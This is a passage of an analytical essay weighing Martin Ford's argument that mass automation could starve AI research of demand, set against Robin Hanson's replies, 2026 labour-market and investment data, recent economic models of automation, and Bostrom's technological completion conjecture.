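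That answers the circularity objection, but not Ford's other worry. Ford replied that the problem was "how much total production is going to occur", not how owners and workers would divide it. Hanson's own paper had raised the possibility that machines might go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters within four years, and Ford imagined how people would react. In his scenario, unemployment passes 15 per cent, then 20. Homeowners stop paying their mortgages because they reason that they will probably lose their jobs anyway and that nobody can evict everyone. Renters then stop paying too. Ford asked whether a larger share for capital meant that those people could pay.

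Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that disruption must reduce production. Ford posted a graph showing that American production fell during the financial crisis. Ford was right on this narrow point. If people are frightened enough to hoard cash, an economy can shrink even while all its machines still work, and Hanson's account of income shares doesn't rule this out.

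But the technology paradox requires a permanent halt, and a slump is temporary. The recession of 2008 and 2009 did not end the long fall in the cost of computing. For Ford's larger argument to hold, demand would have to stay too low for decades. He would also have to explain why the owners of hugely productive machines would leave them idle all that time instead of spending their income, investing it or letting governments redistribute some of it.

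### Whether the rich could be the market

Ford answers the idea that the rich would do the buying with an example. A seller has an hour to sell as many $50 mobile phones as possible and must choose between two doors. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett are behind one, and a thousand ordinary people are behind the other. The seller should choose the thousand, because no billionaire will buy forty phones. The example is persuasive about phones, but two billionaires could still spend far more than a thousand ordinary people on other things, and Hanson claimed that firms would make those things.

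Ford's remarks on economies of scale offer a better argument for his view. If a new phone costs $1 billion to develop, a company can recover the cost by charging 100 million buyers an extra $10 each. With only a thousand buyers, it would have to charge each of them an extra $1 million. The rich may have the money, but they may not want the phone at that price, and the company would learn much less about making it cheaply. *Transforming Luxury to Necessity*, a study of inequality and innovation, models a similar process, in which new products first sell to the affluent at high prices, then get cheaper as the market grows. In the model, greater inequality weakens this process by reducing profits in the mass market, so research shifts towards premium products and growth slows.

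That result falls between Ford's position and Hanson's. It contradicts Hanson's view that innovation is just as feasible for elite products as for mass-market ones, but research slows and changes direction rather than collapsing. Whether this would delay a singularity depends on what the rich want. A rich person who hopes to live for centuries, for example, might pay more for advanced AI than a million people who want better phones.

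*Robin Hanson's Reply to the Luddites*, a blog post, quotes a later comment in which Hanson said more bluntly that "redistribution is not required to maintain demand". The blogger asked why, in that case, every large and prosperous country redistributes so much. The question is fair but not decisive, because voters might want redistribution for its own sake, and rich countries might redistribute because they can afford to. No rich country has tried to run a modern economy without much redistribution, so their history provides no clear test of Hanson's claim.

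### Machines that build machines

The dispute over the rich rests on a broader principle. Ford (2013) argued in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* that a business may sell to another business, but the chain must end with a person or a government that wants the product for its own sake. If nobody buys cars, the carmaker will switch off its robots. In an online discussion of his book, Ford used the example of General Motors buying steel. National accounts do not count the steel separately in gross domestic product, because the price of the car already includes its value. He argued that whatever machines use up in production is the same sort of purchase.

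Ford is right about steel, electricity and spare parts, but national accounts treat a robot as investment and count it when a company buys it. His book lists business investment as a separate part of gross domestic product. His real claim is that firms buy machines because they expect consumers to buy something later.

One way to test that claim is to imagine an economy that pays no wages. Its owners have 100 machines, which in a year can produce 20 more machines or consumer goods of the same value. The owners consume a quarter of the output and use the rest to expand, so they have 115 machines after a year and twice the original number after about five. Their consumption grows at the same rate. All the output is sold, even though three quarters of it is machines for making more machines. As one participant in the online discussion told Ford, the total spending power of consumers matters,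 not their number.

Ford's principle survives this test in one sense, because there is no point in building the machines unless somebody wants what they will eventually make. But it does not follow that a large number of people must be able to buy it. His statement that everything is "ultimately consumed by individual human beings" would be true of an economy with a thousand consumers, but his tunnel model requires a billion.

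The imaginary economy would be fragile, however. Its owners order machines because they expect growth to continue. If they lost confidence, they would have no reason to expand and might not want four times as many consumer goods instead, so three quarters of demand could disappear almost at once. An economy of ordinary shoppers is steadier because people need food and housing every month. So Ford has good reason to fear an economy that depends on the plans of a few owners, even though it need not decline.

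In a footnote to his discussion of the singularity, Ford considers the possibility that superintelligent machines would solve these problems. If something other than consumer demand drives production, he writes, "then we no longer have a market economy", but a planned one. He adds that the Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, also employed many very intelligent mathematicians. The footnote limits his argument to what markets will pay for. A government that wanted a military advantage could fund AI without relying on consumer demand, as long as it could tax the owners of the machines.

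Consumer demand and Gosplan are also not the only options. The owners in the example could trade with one another at market prices and compete without a central plan. Losing the mass market might therefore lead to an unattractive change in who pays for advanced AI and what they want it to do, but not to the halt that the technology paradox describes.

### Income without jobs

Ford proposes that people receive an income whether or not they have jobs, so that they can remain consumers. He asks readers to imagine that 75 per cent of workers are permanently unemployed. Government would then need to provide incomes as one of its core functions, he argues, much as it now protects property. A business owner would dislike the taxes that fund these incomes but would depend on everyone else paying them, just as she now depends on the wages that other firms pay.

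Ford would raise the money through what he calls wage recapture. In his example, a product costs $100 to make, of which $40 is wages, $15 is ordinary taxes and $45 is everything else. Automation cuts wages to $10 and other costs to $35, so the product now costs $60. A new tax of $30 replaces the missing wages and brings the cost to $90. Consumers as a group still receive $40, with $10 from wages and $30 through the government, and the company saves $10 on other costs.

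The plan's weak point is that a company pays $40 in wages and recapture tax whether or not it automates, so it gains nothing simply by replacing a worker. Ford sees the problem and suggests a lower tax on businesses, with a consumption tax making up the rest. Because a consumption tax falls hardest on people with low incomes, he would tax necessities less and luxuries more. He would also keep the money separate from ordinary government funds and pay it out immediately, so that politicians could not spend it on something else.

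The payments would vary. Ford thought that a flat income for doing nothing would take away people's reasons to improve themselves, so he proposed "virtual jobs", which would pay people more for studying, helping in their communities or protecting the environment. The scheme could also support local journalists. An independent board, modelled on the Federal Reserve, would set the rates. Ford also suggested paying people to read books, with AI software writing the comprehension tests. The scheme would give officials a great deal of power over how people spend their time. Restoring demand does not require that power, because in the worked example the payments restore demand whether or not the forty read books.

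Ford acknowledges that his diagnosis resembles Karl Marx's prediction that mass unemployment and falling wages would lead to economic crisis. He rejects Marx's remedies, including the abolition of private property, and wants to preserve the market by ensuring that people can still afford to buy things. He also rejects halting technology, although he expects workers to press for restrictions. He argues that only technical progress can keep making society richer over the long run, and that people will need that wealth to cope with climate change, scarce energy and poverty. He writes that "the problem is not with technology" but with an economic system that distributes purchasing power through jobs.

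If his remedy worked, it would also remove the obstacle that the technology paradox poses to a singularity. Consumers would have money, investors would expect sales, and the research could go on. Funding for that research would then depend partly on tax policy.

### How Ford's view has developed

By 2013, Ford was recommending a guaranteed minimum income, funded by more progressive taxes on the owners of robots and perhaps by a carbon tax. He had also restated the link between demand and invention, writing that investors will not back new ideas without a healthy market. In a world short of consumers, he argued, there would be less of the innovation people associate with Steve Jobs and more of the kind found at Goldman Sachs. This claim is weaker than the technology paradox, since financial firms also pay for fast computers and clever software.

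In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) admitted that in 2009 he had underestimated the pace of progress. He had expected collision-avoidance systems to develop into self-driving cars "over time", and Google presented one within a year. IBM's Watson, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, also surprised him. The book has a chapter called "Super-Intelligence and the Singularity", a subject he had called speculative and mostly left alone in 2009. The chapter follows one on consumers and limits to growth and precedes one on a new economic paradigm.

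Ford still worries about customers. Rising productivity used to raise wages, which raised spending, and he warns that this loop will collapse. He reports that a typical American production worker earned about 13 per cent less in 2013 than in 1973, after inflation, while productivity rose by 107 per cent. He adds that the richest 5 per cent of households accounted for nearly 40 per cent of spending. These figures support his complaint about inequality better than they support the technology paradox, because computing made extraordinary progress during those forty years. In 2009, Ford explained that consumers had borrowed to keep spending. That can explain the years before the financial crisis, but it is less convincing for the whole period.

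Ford also found that others had made the argument long before him. He recounts that in 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution predicted that automation would bring mass unemployment and falling demand, and proposed a guaranteed income. The predicted crisis did not come. Computers could do very little in the 1960s, so the failed forecast is weak evidence about machines that can do much more, but it is a reason to be careful about predicting dates.

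In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, Hanson (2015) reviewed Ford's new book and was no more persuaded than he had been in 2009. He accepted that robots would eventually take most jobs but saw no good evidence that it was happening yet. He concluded that Ford's real concern was inequality and that "all that stuff about robots is a distraction". The criticism is fair to the extent that someone can support a basic income without any view about robots. But it misses Ford's argument about the singularity, in which inequality matters because it might reduce investment.

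Ford later published *Rule of the Robots* in 2021 and a new edition of *Rise of the Robots* on 2 June 2026, which keeps the subtitle *Technology and the Threat of a Jobless Future*. He is also the consulting AI expert for a stock index of companies that expect to profit from robotics and AI. This is consistent with his theory, because he always expected investors to pay for the machines that replace workers. His doubts are about funding for the more ambitious technologies expected to follow.

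Ford is much surer about automation than about the singularity. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, he calls it "inevitable" that machines will at some point become worth buying even in shops and fast-food restaurants, where wages are low. He goes further in a passage about the economist Alan Greenspan, writing that technological progress "will never stop". That claim contradicts the technology paradox, unless he meant it to apply only while machines are taking over ordinary jobs.

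The narrower claim about automation is easier to defend, because a shop that replaces its cashiers saves money at once, and its competitors soon have to do the same. But falling demand could slow even this process. One reader replied to Ford that if desperate people offer to work for very little, a shop may find them cheaper than new machines. Ford expects machines to become cheaper than even these workers. Investors in the singularity can't rely on such immediate savings, because they have to put up trillions of dollars long before anyone knows who will buy the result.

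## How Ford's premises stand in the economy of 2026

Companies worldwide are putting more than $1 trillion into AI in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Investors are therefore already supplying money on the scale that Ford thought the most ambitious technologies would need, while most people still have wages, whereas Ford expected wages to disappear before investment reached that scale.

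### Whether routine work goes first

Some of the hardest intellectual work has turned out to be easier to automate than stocking shelves. People still do most of the cooking, cleaning and driving. But in October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

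Ford could reply that a theorem-proving machine is still what he called narrow AI, a program that excels at one demanding task. He pointed out in 2009 that computers with "insect-level" intelligence could already land aircraft and win at chess. His reply would be harder to defend against tests that cover many kinds of paid work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, set up such a test at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. They give AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good, according to the organisers' description on the website Human Progress.

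In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, nearly twice the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In November 2026 Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise reflects both better models and the stronger scaffolding, the software through which a model works, that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer ones.

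A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is remarkable, but it measures freelance projects, which come with a written brief and a clear end. An employee also has to work out what needs doing and deal with colleagues. The index also contains no warehouse or till work, so it can't show by itself which kind of work is automated first. According to a comparison by Anthropic, which is more useful for that question, language models could in theory perform 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 per cent of those in office and administrative ones. A clerk's work is more routine than a programmer's, but this makes almost no difference to how much of it a model could do. Handling physical objects is mostly what protects a job at the moment.

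Ford was right that office workers would be early targets. He was wrong to place routine jobs in general much lower on the technology curve than what he called "the really amazing things". Superintelligence has not arrived, so mass unemployment could still come first. But the technology paradox depends on a long interval in which people have lost their wages and the advanced technology is still far away and expensive. That interval now looks shorter than it did in 2009.

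### Jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people that month, as Rainey explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The labour force has shrunk by a million over the past year.

That decline matters for Ford's argument because official statistics don't count people who have stopped looking for work as unemployed. The unemployment rate could therefore exclude workers whom machines had permanently displaced. But retirement or lower immigration could also shrink the labour force. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, took the same report as evidence that employers want more workers than they can find. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*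 (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg notes that this leaves out vacancies that employers decided not to fill. The count may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman's modelling put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. At that rate AI would remove 132,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the American labour force, whereas machines in Ford's tunnel replace 40 or 50 per cent of average workers.

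Building the data centres has meanwhile created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to them is 319,000 above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in the bank's June figures. This would not reassure Ford, who in 2009 dismissed the jobs from installing solar panels and wind turbines as "one-time infrastructure jobs". The jobs on a building site in Louisiana also end when the building is finished.

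The recent trend is unclear. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. But Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman's analysts called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" in August, and that by late October a Goldman memo described them as spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Announced cuts could fall while the effects spread if firms are mainly adjusting by not hiring.

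The best evidence on hiring points that way. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could perform. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 against 110, taking November 2022 as 100). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

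Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed occupations it grew by 4 per cent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed them, and they have not cut base pay.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to earlier overhiring by technology companies and to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computing occupations, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also confined to occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which the rival explanations don't predict. But it shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national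 surveys. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for overall changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method, and they don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

Other researchers have found much the same pattern. *GAGI*, a 2026 paper on measuring welfare, cites a study by Atkinson and Yamco, which found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent between November 2022 and December 2025 because new entrants found jobs more slowly. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar findings for Britain. Together, these findings are decent evidence that AI has made it harder to start a career in some office occupations, but that is very far from a collapse in the number of people earning wages.

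### Spending

Average hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent, so an hour's work buys slightly less than it did a year ago. That is bad for workers, but Ford's spiral should push prices down, because firms that lose customers have unsold goods and tend to cut prices. Prices rising by 3.7 per cent a year suggest that spending is keeping up with what the economy can produce, or that something has interrupted supply, neither of which is the problem Ford described.

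Wages are also an imperfect guide to spending. Ford reports in *Rise of the Robots* that the richest 5 per cent of households did nearly 40 per cent of the spending, which implies that a large part of the market depends more on profits and share prices than on pay. Spending in such a market can stay strong for years while ordinary workers fall behind, but it would drop sharply if share prices fell.

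For now, investment is filling the gap that lost wages might otherwise leave. US spending on AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 per cent of gross domestic product. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April that AI is replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it is replacing individual jobs. Ford's spiral begins only if that money sits idle, and when a company dismisses a customer service team and buys servers instead, the money goes to chip makers, electricians and steelworkers, who spend it in turn.

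### Who pays for AI, and what they expect

An investor in AI might hope to profit from consumers who pay for a chatbot, or from businesses that want to employ fewer people. A government might pay for AI to gain an advantage over a rival. In the crisis that Ford predicts, funding that depends on consumer sales would disappear as people lost their incomes, but funding from wage-cutting firms and rival governments could continue.

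Goldman's trillion-dollar total doesn't separate these motives, and no accounting could do so completely, because one data centre can serve all of these customers in the same hour. Share prices don't separate them either, since two people can buy at the same price while disagreeing entirely about who the eventual customers will be. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. By the end of the first day, the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

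The wages saved by replacing workers have not paid for the AI boom so far. Even if each of the 208,000 layoffs saved an employer $100,000 a year, the total would be about $21 billion, or 2 per cent of what companies are spending on AI in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the layoff count is incomplete and covers only the United States while the spending is worldwide, but better data would not close a gap that large.

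Suppose instead that AI suppliers kept half of the saving from every $60,000 job their products replaced. Even ignoring running costs, they would have to replace nearly seven million such jobs to recover one year's $1 trillion within five years, and nearly seven million more to recover the next year's. Investors who expect saved wages to repay them are therefore betting on job losses far larger than any in the data. Losses on that scale would make Ford's worry about consumers much more serious. If they don't happen, investors may lose a great deal of money, unless AI suppliers earn enough by helping people produce more.

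That second possibility could slow progress even without the technology paradox. If revenue grew more slowly than investors had hoped, they would stop funding new data centres. Chip makers would lose orders, the construction jobs would end, and laboratories would have less computing power for training and experiments. This ordinary investment bust would happen because machines had replaced too few people, or had replaced them too slowly to cover the costs, whereas in Ford's argument the money runs out because machines have replaced too many.

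There is some reason to worry about a bust. About a quarter of American workplaces now use AI, up only 0.4 percentage points in Goldman's latest reading, though that is still ahead of what firms had predicted six months before. Wilkins cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak which found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. This is weak evidence about productivity, since busy people may be the keenest users, but it would disappoint firms that bought AI to save labour. However, the rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that the products are becoming much more useful very quickly.

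A bust would probably delay a singularity rather than prevent one. The chips and buildings would still exist, and whoever bought them from bankrupt owners could rent them out cheaply. Researchers would keep what they had learned. But the delay could last years, and a forecast that assumes continuous growth in spending would get the date wrong.

Ford's crisis and a bust could also happen together. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI succeeds so thoroughly that it brings down the financial system. In Fortune's (2026) summary, professionals with excellent credit permanently lose earning power and the $13 trillion American mortgage market cracks. Software companies also default on their loans because their customers use AI to write their own programs. The scenario closely resembles the chain of unpaid mortgages that Ford imagined in his exchange with Hanson.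 Fortune objects that it may underrate how people and institutions adapt. The scenario describes how a crisis might start but gives no reason why the economy could never recover.

### Recent models of automation and demand

When Ford argued with Hanson, he had an intuition about customers but no formal model. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) provides one, in which several identical firms sell the same product and each decides what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. Workers spend part of their wages on the product, so every dismissal reduces the whole industry's sales.

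Suppose an industry has seven firms, and a task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does (values close to those in the paper). Automating the task saves the firm $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage from another job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the $70 not recovered on the industry's product. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that dismissed the worker loses only $5 in sales.

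Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so suppose the cost of integrating AI into the next task rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks a firm has already automated. A firm acting alone stops at 65 per cent, where the $65 integration cost equals the $70 saving minus the firm's $5 share of lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 per cent. In symbols, a firm alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k and the firms together would choose (s − ℓ)/k, where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the total lost sales per task, N is the number of firms and k is how steeply the integration cost rises.

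At 35 per cent automation, each firm's profit would be an average of about $6 per task higher than with no automation. At 65 per cent, it is less than $2 higher, so the owners also lose compared with what they could have had. They can't fix this by agreement, because each firm gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. This is the trap Ford described in the tunnel, and in the model it arises even if business owners aren't short-sighted.

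When AI is only slightly cheaper than people, the owners end up worse off than with no automation. If AI cost $80 per task and firms could integrate it for nothing, each firm would save $20 and lose only $5 in sales for every task it automated, so all seven would automate everything and together lose $15 on every task. With AI at $30 and no integration costs, they would together gain $35 on every task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that when AI produces more per task, firms automate even further beyond what would be best for them as a group, since each tries to take customers from the others. They acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what consumers gain when prices fall.

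Their results on policy cast doubt on Ford's preferred remedy. A basic income paid to everyone would raise sales, but it would not change what a firm saves or loses by automating one more task, so firms would still automate 65 per cent of tasks. A tax of $30 on each automated task would bring that down to 35 per cent. Ford might not mind, since he did not want to slow automation. His wage recapture is also closer to the automation tax than to an ordinary basic income.

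Most of the model's simplifications favour Ford. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product, which assumes away Hanson's reply that the rich would do the buying. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear. If owners spent half of their profits on the product, firms in the example would automate about 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65. But the model leaves out whatever happens to the rest of the profits. In a real economy, owners would spend the money on something else, invest it or leave it idle, and the first two would create sales for other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including more industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all the others. That is true of workers' spending, but it doesn't account for what owners do with their profits.

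The model's main limitation for the question of the singularity is that it covers a single period, without research or growth. It can therefore show that firms waste money by automating too much, but not that technology slows down or stops. If anything, it suggests the opposite in the short run, because firms caught in the trap buy more AI than is good for them, which gives AI companies more customers.

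Other recent models do follow the economy over time, and none of them produces Ford's halt. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income falls as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new kinds of work appear, or about 60 per cent if new tasks balance the automated ones. Contrary to Ford's prediction, shifting income back to workers slightly reduces output, because workers save less and so leave less for investment. This result follows from the model's assumption that savings turn into investment, whereas in Ford's spiral they do not.

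Workers' spending also need not fall when their share of income does. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives conditions under which more AI raises wages while lowering workers' share of income, with working hours and other equipment held fixed. This happens when AI can replace people fairly easily but not too easily. If output grew from 100 to 150 while the workers' share fell from 60 to 50 per cent, they would receive 75 instead of 60. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the wage share collapses in growth models only if machines can eventually do every job. Under the singularity hypothesis, they might. But machines that can do every job can also do research, and Ford's argument requires that they cannot yet do so.

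### What would count for or against Ford

Ford listed signs to watch for over "the next 10-20 years", a period that ends in 2029. He also sketched a graph on which typical incomes rise as machines improve, then fall as machines start to work without people. He would have bet that the economy of 2009 was close to the turning point. That bet looks early, since unemployment is 4.0 per cent in 2026, but the shape of the graph could still be right.

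Ford's best prediction so far is about graduates. He expected automation to have "a disproportionate impact on entry-level positions", and the payroll data fit that well. But he also expected AI to capture experience and judgement in software, so that cheap young workers could compete with highly paid veterans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the opposite. Employment of young people has fallen behind in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has grown where the work depends on knowledge gained through practice. If young people's difficulties spread to workers in their forties, who earn and spend far more, the effect on demand would begin to matter. There is an early sign of trouble for older workers in Goldman's research on displaced workers, which Lichtenberg describes in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting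 to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). People aged 35 and over fared worst. Ford had expected older workers to have "few good prospects" once they lost their jobs.

Ford's more distinctive prediction is that weak spending would eventually put even people whose jobs no machine can do out of work. In November, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and retail lost 6,000, although AI does little of that work. One month of losses can't confirm the prediction, and high prices alone can keep people out of restaurants. Several years of such losses, with falling prices and rising long-term unemployment, would be hard to explain without something like Ford's mechanism. If displaced office workers found other jobs at similar pay, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

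Another test is whether profits fall while layoffs rise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the trap to appear first in industries with many competitors that are all replacing staff, such as customer support. Cheaper technology would normally raise profits there, at least for a time. If profits fell instead, firms might be reducing one another's sales, though investigators would have to rule out price competition as the cause.

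None of this would establish Ford's technology paradox, which is about what happens to research funding after demand falls. A financial crash would not settle it either, because an investment bust would also bring falling share prices and layoffs. The order of events would help distinguish the two, since spending on AI falls before jobs do in a bust but falls last in Ford's account. The clearest evidence against him would be a long slump in consumer spending during which companies and governments kept increasing their spending on AI research.

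## Bostrom's argument that the outcome depends on continued effort

A slump like the one Ford feared could set AI research back by decades, but it would prevent a singularity only if nobody ever resumed the work. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks what people could eventually do if research continued, at any pace, for centuries or millennia.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Technology here means any useful know-how that people can pass on, including language and double-entry bookkeeping. A technology is possible if the laws of physics and the available materials allow it, even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

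Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The way people pour determines where the first piles form, but the whole box fills up if they keep pouring. A capability that nobody funds may arrive by an indirect route, or general advances may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In *Differential Technology Development*, his colleague Sandberg notes that Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s and that engineers had built most of it by 1991. Workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. Long before 1991, electronic computers already provided the same capability and far more, which is why the conjecture concerns capabilities and not particular machines.

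Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that researchers would never develop it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued.

The condition is about science and technology as a whole. If governments banned AI research but let the rest of science continue, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture implies that somebody would reach machine intelligence anyway, perhaps by studying the brain. If such a ban prevented machine intelligence forever, the conjecture would be false. The conjecture is therefore much bolder than the claim that AI research will succeed if it continues. Bostrom accepts that someone might find the underlying idea plausible without believing that the conjecture is strictly true.

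Taken literally, a claim about every possible technology would be false. Sandberg notes that civilisation can reach only finite resources, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this an "uninteresting complaint", because what matters is whether a civilisation could achieve any significant capability it wanted. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, leaves out Bostrom's words "important basic", which makes the claim easier to refute. But Bostrom does not define those words, so a defender could dismiss almost any counterexample as unimportant. Superintelligence is a clear case, though, since few people would call it unimportant.

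### Same capabilities, different histories

The conjecture does not settle when or how fast capabilities are developed. Bostrom says that in a "re-run" of human history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a different time and place, or might never have happened, with "a slow and steady trickle of invention" instead. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 234 years, while one that grows by a tenth of one per cent takes about 6,900. Only the faster growth would look like a revolution. Because a singularity requires rapid change, a world could acquire every capability the conjecture predicts without having one.

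Having a capability is also different from using it. Airlines once offered supersonic passenger flights but stopped. Physicists can make gold from other elements, but nobody does so commercially because it costs far more than the gold is worth. On Sandberg's reading, a civilisation that could build superintelligence whenever it wished would already satisfy the conjecture. The conjecture could then be true even if no superintelligence ever ran, although everyone able to build one would have to keep refraining.

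The order of inventions can matter too, even if all of them are eventually made. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the New World.

### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

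By extinction, Bostrom means that humanity dies out within roughly the next hundred thousand years without leaving successors. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of this within five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom warns that people who consider the danger severe may be more likely to write books about it. Extinction would end all research, so the conjecture's condition of continued effort would fail even if nobody had decided to stop. He lists superintelligent machines among the possible causes, so a singularity could also lead to extinction.

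In the recurrent collapse scenarios, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. An endless global cycle would need a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation, that none of them can counteract, but that never kills everyone. Bostrom thinks such a balance is unlikely to last.

In a plateau, technology stops advancing before it fundamentally changes the human condition. Bostrom finds it implausible that technology will stop near its present level, because history would have to reach its final state just when change is exceptionally fast. He calculated that at the growth rates of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050. A plateau could also come after technology has advanced well beyond today's level.

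Bostrom defines posthumanity broadly, as a radical change in the human condition, such as in population size or life expectancy, and not only as a change to human bodies. His diagram shows two routes to it, one gradual and one through a period of extremely rapid growth. Only the rapid route represents the singularity hypothesis. If medicine added a few years to life in each generation until people lived for many centuries, humanity would become posthuman without any single generation living through a radical change.

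### What could hold technology at a plateau

Bostrom argues that the laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies that would bring it about. His evidence comes from what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can build yet. People used this method before Drexler named it. Sandberg mentions that Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor powerful enough for its weight, correctly identifying what was missing almost two centuries before the first aeroplane.

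Bostrom concedes that such studies won't always settle whether a technology is feasible. For machine intelligence, he also has to assume that a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a human brain, but not that it would be conscious. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 make his assumption much easier to accept than it was in 2009.

The other candidate is that the technology is possible but too difficult. Bostrom distinguishes difficulty that delays the technology from difficulty that prevents it. If the work consists of many hard but feasible steps, it may take a very long time, but people will finish it if they keep going. One of his examples is uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Researchers would first scan a brain in fine detail, then use software to reconstruct its network of neurons, and finally run the network on a powerful computer. Each step is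 formidable, but people can work on it separately and learn from their failures.

Difficulty could cause a permanent plateau only if it could not be broken down like this. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts and engineers get each part right 99 per cent of the time. If they can test each part and replace the faulty ones, they need to make about 10,100 parts. If they can test only the finished machine, and a single fault ruins it without revealing where it lies, each attempt has far less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of success. Bostrom grants that technology would face a real barrier if every route to posthumanity required systems that are hugely complex, tolerate no errors and cannot be developed by trial and error.

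Some writers argue that complexity does create such barriers. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that safety devices make a system more complicated and so give it new ways to fail. Similarly, hiring more guards increases the chance that one of them is working for the enemy. Jaron Lanier's complexity barrier in software was another example, though neural networks have since bypassed it.

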